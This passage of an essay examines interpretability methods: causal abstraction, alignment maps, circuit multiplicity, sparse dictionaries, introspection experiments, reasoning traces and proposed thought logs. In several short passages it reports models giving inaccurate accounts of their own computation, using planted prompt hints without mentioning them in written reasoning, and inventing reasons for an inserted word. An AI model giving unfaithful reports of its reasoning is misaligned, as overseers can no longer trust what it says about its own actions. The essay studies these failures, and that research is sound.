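Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. Here it is three out of four, or 75%. The first row is especially good evidence because the correct answer for each input on its own is "no", but the answer after the swap should be "yes", so the network can't pass by repeating the answer to either input.

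### Choosing what to swap

To carry out a swap, we have to decide which part of the network's activations is $v_1$. Researchers do this with an alignment map $\phi$, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of numbers of the same length. They assign some of the new numbers to $v_1$ and others to $v_2$. A swap then has three steps:

1. Apply $\phi$ to the activations from both inputs.
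2. Replace the numbers for $v_1$ from the first input with those from the second.
3. Apply the inverse, $\phi^{-1}$, to get back to ordinary activations, and let the network continue.

The simplest map leaves the activations as they are, so each variable has to occupy particular units. A linear map lets variables lie along directions in the space of activations, and it could turn the recoded exclusive-or network's states back into OR and AND. A non-linear map can bend and fold that space in complicated ways.

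Atticus Geiger and colleagues proposed a method called distributed alignment search, which finds the map by training. It adjusts $\phi$ until the swaps give the algorithm's answers as often as possible, and researchers then measure the accuracy on new swaps. This saves a lot of searching, but the algorithm's answers then help to shape the map that is supposed to test the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues used linear maps, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them.

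### A lookup table inside the map

Sutter and colleagues proved that, without limits on the map, the test is empty. For any algorithm that solves a task, and any network that meets five conditions, some alignment map gives an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. The conditions are:

1. The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinitely long, as texts and digital images do.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses any information about the input.
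3. In every layer, each possible answer has some pattern of activations that would produce it.
4. The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Most of these are easy to accept. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. They also checked 1,280,000 inputs to a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. The third can fail in theory, but it seems to hold for language models in practice.

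The proof in effect builds a lookup table into the map. Since no layer loses information, the map can give every input its own code and write that code into each of the new numbers. The number assigned to $v_1$ then identifies the whole input, so we can work out from it whether the first two items match. A swap produces a combination that no single input produces, such as the code for D E F F for $v_1$ and the code for A A B C everywhere else. We are free to choose which activations the inverse map assigns to this combination, so we choose ones that make the network answer "yes", because the algorithm predicts that answer.

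The dictionary for the wall had no entry for what would have happened if the typist had pressed "b". This map has an entry for every swap, so it meets the counterfactual requirement that was supposed to rule out the wall. So requiring the right counterfactuals is not enough if we can write the answers into the map.

The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a map. Sutter and colleagues also tested an algorithm that copies the first item and then works out the answer in a single step. Their non-linear maps scored about 50% on it, no better than guessing. A map trained on 1,000 examples scored over 99% on those examples, but with 1,280,000 examples it scored no more than 55% on its training examples. The map was probably too small to memorize so many examples.

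### Algorithms in untrained models

Other non-linear maps were easy to train. The small network for the matching task has three layers of 16 units and gives the correct answer more than 99% of the time. With linear maps, the two-variable algorithm fitted the earlier layers better than the third, which would suggest that $v_1$ and $v_2$ are harder to separate in the third layer. With non-linear maps, it fitted all three layers almost perfectly, so there was no longer a difference between layers to interpret.

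The same thing happened with another task, which two algorithms could solve. The task was to decide whether (P and Q) or (Q and R) is true, where P, Q and R each stand for a match between a pair of items. A network could work out the two brackets first, or it could use the equivalent formula Q and (P or R). Linear maps fitted the second algorithm better, particularly in later layers, while powerful non-linear maps fitted both almost perfectly.

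Sutter and colleagues then tried untrained networks. On the matching task, the most complex maps reached over 80% in a network with random weights. They repeated the test on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. In a typical sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the repeated name is the first or second of the pair.

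Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million weights, learned this task. Yet the algorithm fitted untrained models of every size perfectly when the maps were non-linear. The largest model began to get the sentences right only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map gave nearly perfect accuracy before training began and throughout it. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

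An untrained model doesn't meet the theorem's fifth condition, so these results go beyond what Sutter and colleagues proved. They are also hard to explain unless the map itself had learned the task. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss information that a network stores in other ways, and there is evidence that some networks do this, but if researchers allow any map, a perfect score means nothing. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. They advise using linear maps when a researcher has reason to think that the features in question are linear.

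### Eighty-five circuits for one function

Even very simple maps can allow too many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute exclusive-or. The network was small enough that they could run every possible circuit in it as a separate network, and 85 circuits computed the function perfectly.

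They then tried to interpret each unit in those circuits as a logic gate by letting one range of activations stand for 0 and another for 1. An interpretation was consistent if applying the gate to the labels of earlier units always gave the label of the later one. They found 45,543 consistent interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit. They also started with two algorithms for exclusive-or and looked for places in the network where each might be implemented. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

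When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of their networks had exactly one interpretation. In a larger network that classifies handwritten digits as 0 or 1, they found 3,209 circuits in the last few layers alone.

Some of these explanations may be compatible. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network could run it in both. Exclusive-or is also an unusually weak test, because it has only four inputs apart from small random noise, so a wrong interpretation has few chances to fail. When they trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as gates were added, up to about four. But they see no reason to assume that the problem disappears in large models, and they found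 that preferring the sparsest circuit still left more than one candidate.

They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict and control a network can use any explanation that works. Having several that work is a bigger problem for someone who holds the meaningful-steps view. If 45,543 interpretations of the steps are equally good, giving the steps meanings isn't yet enough to establish which steps the network takes.

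### A direction that works for the wrong reason

A swap along a single direction can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a swap can change the output as if it had changed a feature, when it has really activated a pathway that the network wasn't using.

For example, suppose a network has an input $x$ that is 1 or −1, three hidden units $h_1 = x$, $h_2 = 0$ and $h_3 = x$, and an output of $h_1 + 2h_2$. On ordinary inputs, $h_1$ alone determines the output. The unit $h_2$ could affect the output but is always zero, while $h_3$ carries information about $x$ but the output doesn't depend on it.

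Suppose a researcher labels the direction $h_2 + h_3$ as "$x$". This sum equals $x$ on every input. To replace its value in a run with $x = 1$ with its value from a run with $x = -1$, the researcher has to lower the sum by 2, which lowers $h_2$ and $h_3$ by 1 each.

| Run | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $x = -1$ | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| $x = 1$, with $h_2 + h_3$ swapped | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
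| $x = 1$, with both $h_2$ and $h_3$ swapped | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

In the third row, the output is exactly what $x = -1$ would give, which seems to confirm the label. But the unit that the network normally relies on hasn't changed, and $h_2$ has a value that no input produces. The problem is clear in the last row, where swapping everything in $h_2$ and $h_3$, including the labelled direction, doesn't change the output.

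Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied to Makelov and colleagues in 2024. According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu's group argued that these illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating a swap, and that they depend on how we define causation. Frederik Hytting Jørgensen and colleagues repeated the point about causation in 2025. Méloux and colleagues report that Wu's group also argued that explanations from distributed alignment search still let researchers predict and manipulate the model.

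The small network shows that the point about causation is serious. Since $2h_2$ equals $(h_2 + h_3) + (h_2 - h_3)$, the same arithmetic can be described as having one dormant unit or as having two directions that are always active and cancel each other out. On the second description, the label "$x$" refers to a real contribution to the output, and the swap changes that contribution without changing the other.

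The label also passes both halves of the input-output test adapted from Searle's principle. That is enough if we only want to control the output. But if we want to know how the network gets from $x$ to its answer on ordinary inputs, $h_1$ is a much better explanation, because the network would give the same answers without $h_2$ and $h_3$. Makelov and colleagues conclude only that researchers need more evidence before treating a successful swap as an explanation, not that they should give up swapping directions.

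### Labels from random weights

Sparse dictionaries raise a similar worry about the input half of the test. Thomas Heap and colleagues first called their paper *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. Its later title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), states the consequence for researchers who judge features by automatic scores. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) was still examining whether these dictionaries beat random baselines.

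Random networks preserve information about their inputs, which makes it less surprising that they yield labelled features. Sutter and colleagues proved that a random transformer almost certainly gives different texts different activations, so patterns in the text can survive as patterns in the activations. A dictionary might then contain a feature that is active whenever the text mentions Texas, although the network has never learned anything about Texas. Like the ripples in Millière and Buckner's pond, the activations carry information that the system doesn't use.

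A good match between a feature and the texts that activate it is therefore weak evidence that training produced the feature. Features in trained networks may still be real, since a trained network may also use them. But only the output half of the test can show that it does.

### Making the test harder to pass

The input-output test must limit which maps are allowed, because otherwise even its output half is too easy to pass. Linear maps are a reasonable starting point, since each layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activations before it. If a variable lies along a direction, the next layer can read it in a single step. If reading a variable takes an eight-layer map, the map may be computing something that the network never computes. But linear maps can mislead too, as in the three-unit network, so researchers should also check that a swap leaves the activations within their normal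 range, and that a larger swap containing it has the same effect.

Searle could object that this proves his point, because researchers choose the limit on the maps, and the same network appears to run different algorithms under different limits. The results on the matching task do fit this description. However, the reason for preferring linear maps comes from how the network works, and once researchers have fixed a limit, they can't decide whether an algorithm will pass. The untrained Pythia models, for example, failed with linear maps. Searle's objection still shows that "runs this algorithm" is incomplete until we say which maps are allowed.

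Testing on new inputs helps because a lookup table has no entries for cases outside its training data. In their main experiment with the Pythia models, Sutter and colleagues trained and tested the map on different sentences, but the same names could appear in both. A perfect score on this test did not distinguish the trained model from the untrained one. When they repeated the experiment on the largest model, with entirely different names for training and testing, they could no longer find a map that worked for the untrained version. For the trained version, the non-linear map was still perfect, and the linear map did reasonably well. This is only one task and one model size, and a better-trained map might still succeed on the untrained model.

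Philosophers had already proposed a test like this for people. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes Gareth Evans's example of a language with 100 sentences, made from ten names and ten predicates. A speaker might understand all 100 by knowing what each word means and how to combine them, or by having learned each sentence separately. To find out which, Evans proposes teaching the speaker one sentence with a new name and seeing whether they understand that name with the other nine predicates. Endicott similarly argues, against Searle, that an interpretation of a system is well supported if it continues to make sense of what the system does.

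The third addition is to run the whole procedure on an untrained network and compare the scores. If the algorithm fits both networks equally well, the score is little evidence of what the trained one has learned. Researchers faced a similar problem with probes, which are small programs trained to read a property from a network's activations. A powerful probe can memorise the right answers, so John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019 to test it on a control task that it can solve only by memorising. Aryaman Arora and colleagues applied the same idea to causal abstraction in 2024. Comparison with an untrained network can't detect every error, though. If the three-unit network had learned its weights, an untrained copy would fail the swap, but that wouldn't show that the label on the trained one was misleading.

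The Texas step does fairly well by these standards. Its features are directions that a sparse dictionary learns from the activations alone, without using the fact that Dallas should lead to Austin. The dictionary therefore has no obvious way to contain a lookup table of the right answers, as a map trained on the results of swaps can. But swapping one state for another often pushes features far outside their normal range, as the swap in the three-unit network did to $h_2$. Those swaps are therefore better evidence that the model can use information about Texas than that it does so whenever someone asks about Dallas.

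## Sums that a model explains wrongly

Asked to add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got this answer, it wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. Schools teach this method, but the attribution graph for the same sum shows a different one.

### Two routes to 95

To find out what each feature responds to, the researchers gave the model every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted the feature's activity on a grid. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, and one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 appears as a lattice of dots spaced ten apart.

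The graph for 36 + 59 has two main parallel routes. One estimates the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 leads to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to "the sum is near 92". The other route works out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 lead to a "6 + 9" feature, which works like an entry in a memorised table and leads to "the sum ends in 5".

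The rough estimate of 92 is wrong by three, but it only has to fall within five of the right answer. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so 95 is the closest one to 92. Finding the last digit alone is modular addition, modulo 10.

The model's account is partly correct, since the model does use the fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. But the graph contains no carried 1 and no step that adds 3, 5 and 1. The rough route makes a carry unnecessary because it starts from the size of the whole numbers. Lindsey and colleagues also made a graph for the answer "95" in the conversation where they asked for the explanation, and found the same features. These graphs leave a lot out, so they can't prove that no carrying happens anywhere in the model.

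Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text. It learned to add because training adjusted its weights until the answers were right, and nothing made its explanations match the way it adds.

The label "6 + 9" has better support than the model's account does. The feature is also active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 + 9", the prediction changed to 1998. Another graph helps show whether such a feature means "the sum ends in 9" or only "say 9". In the problem (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push towards the answer 9, but they also feed later features that use the 9 to reach 27.

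### What access would have to mean

We could adapt Searle's connection principle to networks by replacing consciousness with reports, so that an intermediate state has content only if the network could report it. Searle would have rejected this, since he denied Block's access sense of consciousness. The adapted principle concerns only what causes the network's words, not whether the network is conscious.

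"Could report it" is too loose as it stands. If engineers trained the model on the paper by Lindsey and colleagues, it might describe both routes perfectly. But it would know about them only as a physiologist knows about the eye reflex, from reading. Jack Lindsey, the first author of that paper, sets out stricter conditions in a later one. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, requires four things of a model's description of its own state:

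1. *Accuracy.* The description is true.
2. *Grounding.* If the state had been different, the description would have been different too.
3. *Internality.* The state affects the description from inside, and not by way of text that the model has already written.
4. *Metacognitive representation.* The model represents the fact that it is in the state, and doesn't merely put the state into words.

The model's account of carrying is inaccurate. Researchers could test whether it is grounded by replacing "6 + 9" with "9 + 9" while the model is adding. Suppose the answer became 98. If the model still wrote that 6 and 9 make 15, its account wouldn't depend on the step it was supposed to describe. If it wrote that 9 and 9 make 18, the account might be grounded, but the model might also have worked backwards from the 98 it had already written.

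The condition of internality rules out such guesses. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a case in which a model correctly reported its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. A different model, given only the prompt and the text, could work out the temperature equally well, so the first model's report needed no access to anything private.

Another proposal, in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), is to check whether a model's decision and its report share computational structure. For sums, this test might be too easy to pass. A model that writes "6 + 9 = 15" in its report has to add 6 and 9 again, and that alone could activate the same feature.

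### Inserting a concept

Lindsey tested grounding by putting a known state into the model and asking about it. To get a pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. The experiment then adds the resulting pattern $v$ to the activations $h$ at one layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

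where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" and will do so in half of the trials. It then asks whether the model detects one and, if so, what it is about.

A trial counted as a success only if the model wrote that it detected something before it mentioned the word, and then named the right concept. The order matters because an inserted pattern for "bread" makes a model more likely to write "bread", even if nothing in the model has detected the change. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and insertion strength. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an insertion.

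Lindsey also checked whether the patterns simply made the model more likely to say yes. They did not increase the number of yeses to 20 unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. But the ability depended on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, it appeared to recognise the insertion in two of 50 trials. Lindsey regards all these results as indirect evidence for the fourth condition, not a demonstration of it.

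In a further experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's own reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model apologised and said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also inserted "bread" into the activations from before the reply, the model was more likely to say that it had meant the word. This claim depended on an internal state, but the model made up the reason it gave for using the word.

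### Detecting without identifying

Later experiments confirmed that models can detect an insertion but cast doubt on how well they can identify what was inserted. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen and Llama. At the best layer, Qwen reported an insertion in 53.9% of its usable answers and Llama in 31.7%, with no false alarms in a few dozen controls. Neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it was "apple" about three quarters of the time.

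Lederman and Mahowald's controls were also less reassuring than Lindsey's. At many layers, an insertion made the models just as likely to say that *another* model had received one. Even at a setting where this problem was small, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported insertions more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald think the effect is real. But they think the models detect only that something is unusual and then guess what it is.

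Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that some features in Google's Gemma 3 make the model answer "no" by default. An inserted pattern activates earlier features that suppress these, so the model can answer "yes". Different concepts activate different early features, but these act on a common set of later ones. The model names the concept through largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

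The models may only be reacting to anything unusual. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported these as insertions. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a third possible answer, Llama performed near chance, while Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened.

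This is strong evidence that the reports don't track insertions in particular, but weaker evidence that the models have no access to their states. A person can notice a ringing in the ears without knowing the cause. Singh and colleagues accept that a system might monitor its states without knowing their source, but they point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size. The rule's reports would be accurate, grounded and internal, and only Lindsey's fourth condition would exclude it.

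In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed one of nine sentences and asked models which one. They compared the answers with those of a probe trained to read the disturbance's location from the activations. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, the probe was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, which is chance. By the end of training, the model reached 89.6%. The activations therefore contained the information long before the model could report it. The probe also did better than chance on the network's initial random weights, so a correct report may need only a trace of the disturbance that is very easy to read.

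*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes inserting a state labelled "pain" into a model. The state changed what the model did, and a probe could still detect it at the point where the model formed its answer. Yet the model reported the state no more often than matched controls, with one exception, where the excess was 2.2 percentage points. After training, the model could name the state without error. These results are not evidence for or against the model feeling anything.

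Whether that model could report the state before its training depends on whether training removed a blockage or added an ability, as with Block's objection to Searle. Macar and colleagues provide a case that looks more like a blockage. When they removed the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from none to 7.3%. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), an earlier insertion had almost no effect on the model's answers by default, but a change of prompt was enough to alter this. After reading a text about how it might be able to identify insertions, the model identified 39.9% of them, with 0.8% false alarms.

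Training can also produce correct reports that don't depend on the state they describe. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found this after ordinary training on examples, and reduced it by changing the internal signal during training. Anyone using reportability as a test of content would therefore have to say which prompts and kinds of training count, because the same state would pass or fail depending on the choice.

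### Written steps about the wrong maze

The model explained 36 + 59 after it had answered, so the explanation can't have helped to produce the answer. Many models now write out their reasoning first, so this text does lie between input and output, but it can still be misleading. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which models used hints planted in the prompt but usually didn't mention them in their written reasoning.

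Ordinary prose is hard to check, because readers can interpret it in several ways. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, therefore trained small language models from scratch on a task where a program can check every step. The model receives a maze on a 30 × 30 grid and has to give a path from start to goal. Before the path, it writes a record, or trace, of a search by the standard algorithm A\*, which always explores the square with the lowest value of

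$$f = g + h$$

where $g$ is the number of steps from the start and $h$ is the distance to the goal in rows plus columns, ignoring walls. A square four steps from the start, and three columns and two rows from the goal, has $f = 4 + 5 = 9$. The trace lists each square the algorithm considers, with both numbers.

Some models trained on 500,000 mazes with the correct paths and traces. Others trained on the same mazes and paths, but the researchers shuffled the traces so each described a search through a different maze. A third group trained on only mazes and paths. The table shows the share of 1,000 test mazes for which each model found a legal path.

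| Training mazes | Training text | Same kind of maze | Caves carved by a random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Paths only | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Without loops | Correct traces and paths | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Without loops | Swapped traces and correct paths | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Correct traces and paths | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Random walls | Swapped traces and correct paths | 89.1% | 95.4% |

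Training on traces about the wrong maze helped at least as much as training on correct ones. The models trained on wrong-maze traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were given. The models trained on correct traces usually did. But when these models were tested on the kind of maze they were trained on, 2.3% of their correct answers followed an invalid trace for mazes without loops, and 18.9% did for mazes with random walls. Reinforcement learning then raised the random-wall model's accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the validity of its traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

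The swapped traces still had the right format and described plausible searches, so the result doesn't show that any text will do. In a smaller experiment, swapping only some of the traces lowered the model's accuracy at first, but it recovered as the proportion of swapped traces grew. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the traces need to be consistent more than they need to be correct. They claim that written steps needn't have a meaning people can read, but they don't rule it out. *Position* (2025) warns that ordinary models' traces contain familiar phrases that make readers assume the reasoning behind them is sound.

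### Why activations are a different case

Someone who holds the endpoints-only view can fairly take the mazes as proof that the text of a trace can be meaningless, but not that the rest of the computation can be. A model runs all its layers to produce each word of a trace, and its attention layers let later words draw on the activations behind earlier ones. Those activations might hold information about the right maze even while the text describes the wrong one. The experiment compares texts and answers, so it can't show whether they do. Valmeekam and colleagues allow that the traces may have a role that mechanistic interpretability could explain.

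The timing of the swap matters too. Researchers patch activations in a network that has already learned to use them, but Valmeekam and colleagues swapped the traces before training, so their models could learn from the start not to rely on the traces' content. A test comparable to patching would be to take a model trained on correct traces, replace its trace with one for another maze halfway through a run, and see whether the path changed.

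Researchers also chose the words of the traces, and training rewarded the models for reproducing those words whether or not they were useful. Researchers don't give a network activations to reproduce, and training changes activations only insofar as they affect the output. This doesn't guarantee that every activation has a meaning, but it gives us more reason to look for a use in the activations than in text that researchers shuffled on purpose.

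### Steps that the model cannot report

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, draw on accounts close to Harding's. These accounts require that a feature play a causal role in the relevant behaviour and that the model use it in a way that explains its success. Neither condition concerns what the model reports about itself. One of their examples shows that a feature can control such a report even when the report is false. Researchers at Anthropic had found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When they held this feature at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

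"The sum is near 92" is a good candidate for a representation by Beckmann and Queloz's standard, even if the model can never report it. It would have no content under the version of Searle's principle that requires reports. That is hard to accept if content is supposed to help explain the answer, because the last digit alone doesn't explain why the model's answer was 95 and not 85.

We don't usually decide what belongs in an explanation of people's behaviour solely from their own reports either. In experiments that Nisbett and Wilson published in 1977, people confidently explained their choices with reasons that had not caused them. Psychologists still assumed that the choices had causes, and looked for them.

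The two accounts of addition also predict different mistakes. For 32 + 54, a person who uses the school method can't go wrong by forgetting to carry, because 2 and 4 make only 6. If the model uses two routes and researchers raise its rough estimate from 86 to 96, it should answer 96, with the last digit still correct. The model's own explanation gives us no reason to expect that mistake.

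## A proposed log of a machine's beliefs and goals

A language model can be wrong about how it added two numbers, so researchers who want to know what it believes or is trying to do can't simply ask it. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes working this out from the computation. The result would be what he calls a thought log, a running record of a system's beliefs, goals and suppositions. His example, slightly reworded, is a log for a chess program:

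- Goal: win this game.
- Judgment (80% sure): moving the queen to f8 will win.
- Goal: move the queen to f8.
- Action: move the queen to f8.

Each of the first three entries records what philosophers call a propositional attitude, which is an attitude, such as belief or desire, towards a proposition that can be true or false. A separate program would write the log using the network's weights and activations and, where necessary, facts about the network's surroundings. Chalmers expects the activations to contain active thoughts and the weights to contain standing beliefs, like those people keep while asleep.

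The idea goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out from those facts what Karl believed, wanted and meant. Nobody knows that much about a person, but engineers know nearly that much about a network.

### Why a list of concepts falls short

Sparse dictionaries already give researchers a list of the concepts active in a model. But Chalmers points out that "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether the model represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even knowing the whole proposition isn't enough, because a system that handles loans might represent the proposition that lenders often refuse a certain group either as a belief or as a goal.

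To translate activations into propositions, researchers need a theory of what gives a state its content. Chalmers finds two ideas in most such theories. The first is information, meaning that a state represents whatever it correlates with under the right conditions, such as those during training. The second is use, meaning that a state represents whatever later processing and behaviour are directed at. He notes that information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, while use works better for those concepts but often leaves the content undecided. Many theories therefore combine the two.

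These are the two halves of the input-output test adapted from Searle's principle. Chalmers reaches them without using that principle, and judges the existing methods partly by which half they cover.

| Method | Main evidence | What it offers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | Use | Finds the layers that matter most to a particular fact | Works on one chosen fact at a time, and only on beliefs |
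| Probing | Information, sometimes checked by intervention | Can recover whole propositions | Researchers must choose the propositions and know which are true; no goals |
| Sparse dictionaries | Information, plus use when researchers amplify a feature | Can find concepts nobody thought to look for | Mostly concepts, with no clear way to combine them or identify attitudes |
| Chain of thought | The model's own words | Comes as sentences, sometimes with goals and probabilities | Often inaccurate or incomplete, and only relevant to models that reason this way |

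In causal tracing, researchers disrupt a model's activations for "The Eiffel Tower", then restore them in one place at a time to see which bring back the answer "Paris". They can then retrain the most important layer to produce "Rome". The edited model even recommends flying to Rome to see the tower. But when the prompt is "Rome has a tower called", it doesn't answer "the Eiffel Tower", so Chalmers doubts that the method has found a robust belief.

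He also warns that a feature may not be a concept. A dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet contained a feature for sycophancy, but people can flatter someone without thinking about flattery. The feature might describe how the model is behaving rather than anything it represents.

### Bob, Peru and the missing verb

Anna Tsvetkov questions whether researchers have found propositions in networks at all. Tsvetkov, in *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?*, a draft still in progress, concentrates on an experiment by Jiahai Feng and colleagues that Chalmers finds suggestive. A language model reads "Bob lives in Peru" and "Alice lives in Laos". The activations for the $k$-th name $E_k$ and the $k$-th country $A_k$ are approximately sums:

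$$Z_{E_k} = f_E(E_k) + b_E(k), \qquad Z_{A_k} = f_A(A_k) + b_A(k)$$

Here $f_E$ and $f_A$ encode the word, while $b_E$ and $b_A$ act as tags that link each name to its country. Bob and Peru have matching tags, and so do Alice and Laos. A probe that reads both words and tags can report that Bob lives in Peru.

Tsvetkov calls this associative binding and compares it to giving two files the same folder label, which doesn't merge their contents. The probe may be what puts the proposition together. She thinks a real proposition requires structural binding, which combines the parts into one representation, for example by joining them into a longer list of numbers:

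$$[\text{Bob};\ \text{tag};\ \text{lives};\ \text{Peru};\ \text{tag}]$$

Joining the lists seems less important than she suggests. We could already write the model's activations at every word as one long list, and a later attention layer can read from several words at once either way. If researchers swapped the tags on Peru and Laos, and the model then answered that Bob lives in Laos, the tags would be doing what a proposition has to do to answer that question.

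Her point that the verb is missing is more serious. The tags show that Bob and Peru belong together but not whether Bob lives there or has just left. If "Bob admires Alice" and "Alice admires Bob" each gave the two names a shared tag, the tag couldn't show who admires whom. A thought log therefore needs evidence of a state that differs between these sentences, and altering that state must change the model's answers in the right way. This is a weaker condition than Tsvetkov's, but the experiment with countries doesn't meet it.

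Tsvetkov's second condition requires a reliable way to infer attitudes from a model's states. Researchers have found a direction in activation space that controls whether a model refuses a request. A refusal could come from a desire not to help or from a belief that the request is forbidden, and we couldn't tell which to log from the refusal alone. Researchers later found several independent directions that produce refusals, and because features overlap, one direction might contribute to several attitudes.

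Her third condition is that the log must be short enough to read. A log of every belief could be endless, because anyone who believes that a queen move wins is arguably also disposed to believe that either the move wins or the moon is made of cheese, and so on with any other claim. Chalmers suggests logging only active thoughts, or only significant ones. Tsvetkov replies that a stereotype in a model's weights could skew its answers without becoming an active thought. Choosing entries by their causal effects might include the stereotype but could leave out attitudes whose small effects add up.

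Readers can add trivial consequences themselves, such as the one about cheese, so leaving them out of the log is not a serious problem. The risk is that readers will also add consequences that the network never draws. Tsvetkov describes a network that gives correct directions around Manhattan, although a map reconstructed from its routes contains impossible streets. A reader who saw those directions in a log would naturally assume that the network had a coherent map.

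### Do the attitudes explain anything?

Chalmers asks for more meaning than anyone else who holds the meaningful-steps view. Each step in his log is a complete thought, and he wants to add links showing which thoughts were reasons for others. But he doesn't claim that such a log is the only good way to explain a network, and he grants that an account of the algorithm will often predict better. He argues that such an account may be too hard for people to follow, doesn't explain why the system acted, and may miss generalizations.

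We can test this argument on the chess program by saying that it gives every legal move a score and plays the highest-scoring one. This explanation is short, covers every position, and even gives a kind of reason for each move, but it mentions no beliefs or goals. Chalmers's three complaints therefore apply much more to a list of multiplications than to a good summary of the algorithm.

Attitudes would add something if the same proposition had different effects as a belief and as a goal. For example, if the program is playing White and believes "Black has lost the queen", it should choose moves that would be good if the black queen were gone. If it has the same proposition as a goal, it should try to capture the queen. If researchers could insert the proposition in both ways and get both results, they could use "believes" and "wants" to predict something that they could not predict from the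 summary about scores.

There is already evidence that such a log could record beliefs. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. They used probes to read the positions of the discs from its activations, and when they changed the state for a black disc to that for a white one, the network chose moves that suited the changed board. There is much less evidence about goals, and Chalmers says it isn't obvious that current methods can identify them.

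### What Searle would object to

Searle would say the log is full of deep unconscious thoughts, which he thinks cannot exist. Chalmers answers by proposing "generalized propositional attitudes", which don't require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and aim for 70.

Searle could object that if a thermostat has goals, water running downhill should have the goal of reaching the bottom. Tsvetkov similarly complains that nobody can evaluate claims about generalized attitudes until Chalmers says exactly when a system has them. The input-output test suggests one possible condition. A thermostat has one part that tracks the temperature and another that sets the target, and we can change either separately and predict what the heating will do. A stream has no target to reset. This difference separates the two, but it doesn't give the thermostat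 intrinsic intentionality, and Searle would still call its goal as-if intentionality.

Searle's point about aspectual shape is harder to avoid, because a log has to use particular words. Chalmers suggests that when content depends on the environment, "the clear liquid around here" can often replace "water" without much loss. Searle would object that this is how the researcher describes the liquid, and that nothing shows the network represents it the same way.

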